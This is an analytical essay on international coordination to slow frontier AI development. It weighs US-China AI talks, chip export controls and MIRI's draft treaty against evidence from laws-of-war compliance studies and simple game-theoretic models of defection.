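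Open-weight models make a slowdown among a few companies harder. An agreement among American companies would not stop Moonshot from publishing a stronger successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro. While the members waited, open-weight models would get closer to the frontier, and some of the abilities the members were handling carefully would become available to everyone.

Supporters of pacing can answer that only the strongest models pose the worst dangers, and that outsiders would need large numbers of advanced chips to train them. Companies could also use the extra time to improve defences against weaker models. This argument is reasonable for systems that can automate AI research but weak for cyberattacks, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is already good at hacking despite Moonshot's precautions.

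### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, which is the closest anyone has come to Amodei's third step. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held a first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their regular trade talks. Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, during which the governments agreed to hold a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

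The two governments' official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November 2026". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

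Bessent described the purpose of the dialogue on 10 November as guarding against shared risks and avoiding misunderstandings, and he expected the governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

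Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials held the promised round of the dialogue that month. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention such a round. In that account, Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

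The most specific result comes from the American side, where Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the promise inconsistently. In remarks carried by AsiaOne, he spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of major military operations. The narrower version would leave many smaller attacks to machines. The Chinese account contains only Xi's more general remark about human control.

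None of this limits how either country trains or releases AI models. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An incident channel is easier to accept because neither side has to give up much or trust the other's restraint. It might make later limits easier to negotiate if officials get used to admitting when something has gone wrong. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

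### Chips as pressure on outsiders

Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and American companies design most of the best ones. The United States therefore tries to slow Chinese developers by restricting which chips they can buy. The most advanced chip China can get under licence is the H200, which Bessent called Nvidia's second tier. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

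Anthropic supports such controls. It argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The Decoder interprets a June 2026 essay by Amodei as a plan for an alliance of democracies that uses export controls and supply chains to wall itself off from autocracies.

Members of a slowdown agreement could use chip controls to keep outsiders far enough behind that members can take their time, or they could offer to lift the controls for outsiders who join. It is difficult to do both. Amodei's plan seeks coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", so China would have to limit its AI development and would still not get the chips.

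This differs from the trade restrictions in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a state could escape by joining. A Chinese government that accepted a speed limit under these conditions would be agreeing to stay in second place. Chinese leaders could easily resent a slowdown that preserved the American lead, as Japan resented its naval ratio.

A government can stop selling chips but cannot take back those it has sold, so it has good reason to want proof that China is complying before it relaxes the rules. Supporters of waiting can also argue that a country has more reason to negotiate when it is behind.

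Recent events support both sides a little. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of the fragile détente between the United States and China. Yet Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety three days after the Commerce Department acted. But he was not asked to accept limits, so his request is weak evidence of how China would react to a proposed slowdown.

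The controls may also weaken over time. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, and he thought they were probably many years behind. If they catch up sooner, the United States will lose both its means of holding China back and the main thing it could offer in a negotiation.

### A treaty meant for everyone

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty with a much wider scope. It would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until this could be done safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition, which other states would join under the same limits.

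The draft sets those limits by computing power. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be allowed under supervision. Members would move large groups of chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor, and ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems.

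A common ceiling avoids part of the problem with chip controls because it sets the same limit for China and the United States. MIRI's researchers admit that their plan would give up the American lead, forgo some useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create some danger of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous.

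The draft differs most from the older weapons bans in that members would enforce its prohibitions even against states that refuse to join. MIRI's coalition would keep AI chips from non-members and pressure them to join. If there were credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage the project or, as a last resort, destroy its data centres by force.

This follows from MIRI's view that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, which would mean that a ban fails if it tolerates even one determined outsider. The legal basis is much weaker. A treaty does not normally bind states that have not accepted it, and the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Members would have to argue that building superintelligence was close to an attack, which many governments would dispute.

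A coalition can also realistically threaten force against only some states. It might disable a data centre in a small country without starting a larger war, but it could hardly bomb one in the United States or China. The draft therefore needs both countries to join willingly from the start, and as of November 2026 they had agreed on little more than how to warn each other of an accident.

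## How far the weapons record applies to AI

No group of developers or states has yet tried the kind of slowdown that Amodei or MIRI proposes, so predictions about one have to draw on other agreements. Any single weapons ban is weak evidence, because each has its own peculiarities. Political scientists have partly avoided this problem by comparing how states behaved in nearly all wars between states since 1900.

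### Compliance across a century of wars

In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the political scientist James Morrow explained compliance mainly by reciprocity. A later book draft, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009), describes the data in detail. Morrow covered wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of enemies, he and his assistants judged how each side had treated the other on nine subjects, including chemical and biological weapons, aerial bombing, prisoners and civilians. They scored the severity and frequency of violations and sorted the results into four levels of compliance. Of 947 cases, 41 percent showed full compliance, 32 percent high, 21 percent low and 6 percent noncompliance.

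Enemies tended to behave alike. Their records differed by more than one level in only 76 of 1,066 comparisons. When one side broke a rule first, the other had about a five in six chance of breaking it within five days.

States complied fully in 42 percent of cases when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty and in 39 percent of the others. But after allowing for the subject, the type of government and other influences, Morrow found that joint ratification made each side match the other's conduct more closely. This matching was 28 to 162 percent stronger than in other cases. A state that expects a reliable response has more reason not to commit the first violation.

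Compliance was worst in wars where only one side had ratified the treaty, the cases that most resemble an insider fighting an outsider. Adding the two sides' levels together gives a score from 2, when both comply fully, to 8. The score averaged 4.23 when only one side had ratified, 3.78 when both had, and 3.74 when neither had. The first figure supports the worry about partial-scope agreements. The near tie between the other two is a reason for caution about such averages, which mix different subjects. For example, no treaty on aerial bombing ever took effect, so every bombing case counts as one where neither side had ratified, and bombing had a fairly good record.

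Compliance was best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on the treatment of civilians. Morrow thinks this depends largely on who can break the rule. Any armed soldier can shoot a civilian, but soldiers can't use gas unless their commanders supply it.

The record on gas is less impressive than it looks, because Morrow counted a state as complying if the specialist sources reported no use, even if it had no gas. At least one side used chemical or biological weapons in 23 of 102 pairs of enemies, and in 14 of those 23 only one side did, as in Ethiopia and China.

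### Why another study found no effect

In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians than other states in interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. Signing made no visible difference even for democracies, or in wars where both sides had joined the treaty. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition and wars against guerrillas, and when they had expansive aims. Valentino and colleagues argue that states kill civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production.

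The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Valentino and colleagues looked only at the treatment of civilians, where Morrow also found the worst compliance. They counted deaths, which rise with the length and size of a war, whereas Morrow graded conduct on a four-step scale. Morrow also found that joint ratification improved compliance through the threat of retaliation, and civilians usually can't retaliate. The studies still disagree about democracies, since Morrow found that they complied better with treaties they had ratified.

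Neither study can show whether treaties cause restraint, because states that already intend to comply are more likely to ratify. Morrow partly accepts this, since he treats ratification by a democracy as a signal of its intentions. An experiment can avoid this problem. In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton used a survey experiment to test whether public opinion pressures governments to comply, and found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply when they expect the other side to do the same.

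### Wars that the earlier studies left out

Both data sets exclude colonial wars, so they leave out many of the people whom the older weapons bans failed to protect. In *A Particular Difference*, Fazal and Greene (2014) could not add those wars, but they reran both analyses with a new variable for whether a European state was fighting a non-European one. Valentino and colleagues had found that ethnic and religious differences in general did not explain attacks on civilians, but Fazal and Greene found that this one mattered and that violations of the law of war were significantly more likely in wars between European and non-European states.

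In *Civilized Barbarism*, MacDonald (2023) assembled 193 cases of colonial war from 1816 to 2003. Three-quarters of the states in these wars targeted civilians, compared with less than a third in wars between states. Some of the gap reflects tactics, because colonial powers were more likely to target civilians when their opponents fought as guerrillas. But they were also more likely to do so when they saw their opponents as racially different.

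The treatment of prisoners of war is harder to interpret. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's finished book, reports that about 4 percent of Western prisoners died in German camps during the Second World War, compared with 57 percent of Soviet prisoners. The Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties, but the Soviet Union had not. Nazi racial beliefs could also explain the gap, so the comparison can't show how much ratification mattered.

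This newer research is good evidence that outsiders fare badly under rules made by insiders, but much weaker evidence that insiders then stop keeping the rules among themselves. Whether insiders keep the rules matters most for an AI agreement among a few members.

### A model with five members

An outsider could undo such an agreement if it became likely enough to overtake a member. Suppose a member gains G from mutual restraint and loses L if an unrestrained outsider overtakes it, which happens with probability p. Restraint is worthwhile as long as G is greater than p × L. If G is 10 and L is 40, the limit is p = 10/40, or 0.25. These numbers are invented, and the limit depends only on their ratio.

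Five members, A to E, face different risks, perhaps because some have a larger lead than others. A member that leaves becomes another unrestrained rival, so each departure raises p for those who stay, in this example by 0.06. Suppose E leaves for an internal reason, such as a new chief executive.

| Member | p at the start | After E leaves | After D leaves | After C leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
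| A | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.28 | Gone |
| D | 0.20 | 0.26 | Gone | Gone |
| E | 0.24 | Gone | Gone | Gone |

At the start, all five are better off staying. E's departure pushes D over the limit, D's departure pushes C over, and C's departure pushes out both A and B. The group collapses because D had only 0.05 to spare and each departure adds more than that. If each departure added 0.04, D's risk would rise to 0.24 and the other four would stay.

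Who leaves first also matters, because an agreement could survive losing the member most worried about being overtaken but collapse if the least worried one left. Suppose each departure adds 0.04 to every remaining member's risk, but A leaves first instead of E. E's risk rises to 0.28, so E leaves. D, C and B then each reach 0.28 in turn and leave too. A, the least worried member, may well be the market leader, and the members it leaves behind are the ones closest to the level of risk at which they would leave.

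Lowering p makes the group much more stable. If every member's p started 0.07 lower, the group would survive any single departure even if each exit raised the remaining members' p by 0.06, because E's p would rise only from 0.17 to 0.23.

Verification lowers p because members find out early if one of them is secretly racing, so they lose less ground before they respond. It helps less with an outsider that races openly. A larger lead also lowers p, because an outsider needs longer to catch up, but p rises again as the members use up that lead. This is the difficulty with Amodei's plan to start with democratic developers.

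Restraint by the outsider lowers p most directly, but a promise made under pressure may be unreliable. In his review, Chilton infers from Morrow's theory that it is a mistake to pressure countries into ratifying treaties, because ratification then reveals less about what they intend. Chip controls might still slow an outsider even if nobody trusts its promises.

A more dangerous race can also make an agreement more stable by raising G. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes this point with a simple 2025 model of two rival blocs. The more an agreement reduces the chance of catastrophe, the more security a bloc gives up by leaving. In the five-member example, raising G from 10 to 14 moves the limit from 0.25 to 0.35, and the group again survives any single departure. The two-bloc model also suggests preferring the agreement that gives the first defector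 the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race.

### Limits on building instead of use

Most weapons bans restrict what an army may do to an enemy, whereas AI limits restrict what a developer may build. An army can store gas for years without gaining much on its rivals, but a developer that trains a stronger model can sell it immediately and use it to help build the next one. The advantage of developers outside an AI agreement therefore grows even in peacetime, which makes an agreement with few members less stable than a ban on weapons use with few members.

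Retaliation also works less well for AI. A government that feared gas attacks could threaten to use gas itself, but a developer that answers a rival's reckless training with its own adds to the danger it faces. Chilton notes that Morrow's theory has trouble explaining treaties that create public goods, such as climate treaties. An agreement to prevent AI disasters is partly such a treaty, since a developer that ignores it still benefits from everyone else's caution.

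Limits on building frontier models have some advantages within the group. Training such a model takes thousands of chips and approval from senior executives, so members would rarely have to wonder whether a junior employee had broken the agreement alone. In this respect, training is more like using gas than mistreating civilians. Members would also have less reason to redefine who deserves protection, because it is hard to build a model that endangers only outsiders.

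Agreements are also somewhat easier to sustain when there are few parties. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that when only a few labs are racing, each can identify possible partners and see whether they break an agreement. But the labs still have to pay to negotiate and verify each deal, and the paper describes direct cooperation as unprofitable at present.

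### Accidents that hurt the builder

An AI accident could harm every member, including the company that caused it, which generally makes restraint more stable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when that risk alone would restrain two companies that care only about profit.

In their model, each of two companies chooses how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research progresses at a fixed rate below full speed. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, they can't both keep racing in equilibrium, and each slows down out of self-interest. At intermediate risk, either pattern can sustain itself, and whether the companies race or hold back depends on what each expects of the other.

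Suppose the companies start level with safety research, and the yearly risk is the same however far ahead of it they get. They both do better by keeping pace with safety research than by both racing if the risk is greater than (1 − g) × (α − β), where g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both companies race. If safety research moves at half speed and profits grow by 10 percent a year, the threshold is (1 − 0.5) × 10 percent, or 5 percent a year. The companies may still race when the risk is somewhat above this threshold, because each gains by pulling ahead of the other.

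Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a company that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a good argument for putting outside evaluators inside companies.

The model includes only two companies, both inside the arrangement, and both know how large the risk is. Real developers disagree about the risk, and one that thinks it is small would presumably race. If that developer is an outsider, its accidents can still harm the members, so their own restraint gives them less safety. Shared danger therefore stabilizes a small agreement only if the main outsiders also believe the danger is real. The risk of harming one's own side does not always sustain restraint. Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty although mines can kill their own citizens. But a minefield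 endangers people nearby, while the worst AI accidents could affect everyone.

### Copying and speed

Knowledge of how to make poison gas spreads, but every army still needs its own supply. By contrast, anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights can run the model without repeating the training. This makes an agreement with few members less stable, because outsiders can close much of the gap cheaply. But copying alone can't put an outsider ahead, so an outsider will slow down when the members do unless it can train its own frontier models.

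Secrecy offers limited protection. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb. Soviet spies undermined the project's security, and Ord argues that key ideas about powerful AI would leak at a similar rate even under equally strict security. If so, members that delay safety work until just before they build such a system would have little time for it, because rivals would be close behind.

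AI also changes faster than governments usually negotiate, which again makes an agreement less stable. MIRI's draft treaty would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations. If developers learn to use computing power three times as efficiently each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a run at that limit would in two years achieve what takes about nine times as many operations today. The limit would therefore become less restrictive every year unless members kept lowering it or, as MIRI proposes, also restricted research.

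Slow procedures would also do more harm in AI than they did in naval arms control. The naval treaty of 1936 made members wait three months before exceeding its limits in response to an outsider. The wait was tolerable because a battleship took years to build, and the governments that raised the tonnage limit in 1938 still had time to change their designs. An AI developer with a six-month lead could lose half of it during the same wait.

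Morrow's data suggest that members should settle such procedures in advance. States that broke a rule of war tended to do so early, and the daily risk of a first violation fell by more than half within the first month of fighting. If AI developers behave similarly, they are most likely to break an agreement at the start, when its inspection system is probably least ready.

### The dispute over arms control as a guide

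Some scholars think these differences make arms control a poor guide to AI. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, lists the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and nobody knows how quickly it will develop.

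The objection about general use is probably the most serious. Governments could ban sarin without giving up anything most of their citizens wanted. A limit on training frontier models could delay new medicines and better software, so members would keep giving up benefits even if no rival threatened them. The objection about detection is weaker for frontier training, which needs many chips, than for copying or running a finished model.

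Hatz defends comparing AI to nuclear weapons without denying that they differ. Researchers often use nuclear history to describe a strategic problem precisely, to learn which policies fail, or to get ambitious proposals considered. None of these uses requires AI to be very similar to a nuclear weapon. Even finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful.

This is a reasonable defence of studying arms control, but anyone who makes it concedes much of the critics' case against copying arms control institutions. Making an ambitious proposal respectable also doesn't show that it would work. Hatz included only works that engage seriously with nuclear cases and make recommendations for AI, so we can't tell from the review how many scholars looked at the analogy and gave up on it.

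Other defenders rely more heavily on the comparison. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons as the strongest precedents for AI limits because they combine legal duties with technical inspections. These treaties give reason to think inspections can work when governments cooperate, but less reason to think they can work when a government wants to cheat, as Syria did by hiding chemical weapons.

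*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also relies mainly on nuclear precedents, though it grants that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly. One reason it gives is that AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence, which makes the comparison easy to explain but not necessarily correct. Another is that both technologies could threaten human survival. This reason is more relevant, but governments that agree about the danger may still disagree about who should hold back.

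Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Hatz summarizes, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to see AI proposals that lock in one country's lead as similarly unfair. They say the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each had become vulnerable to the other and saw that it would benefit from the limits. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.
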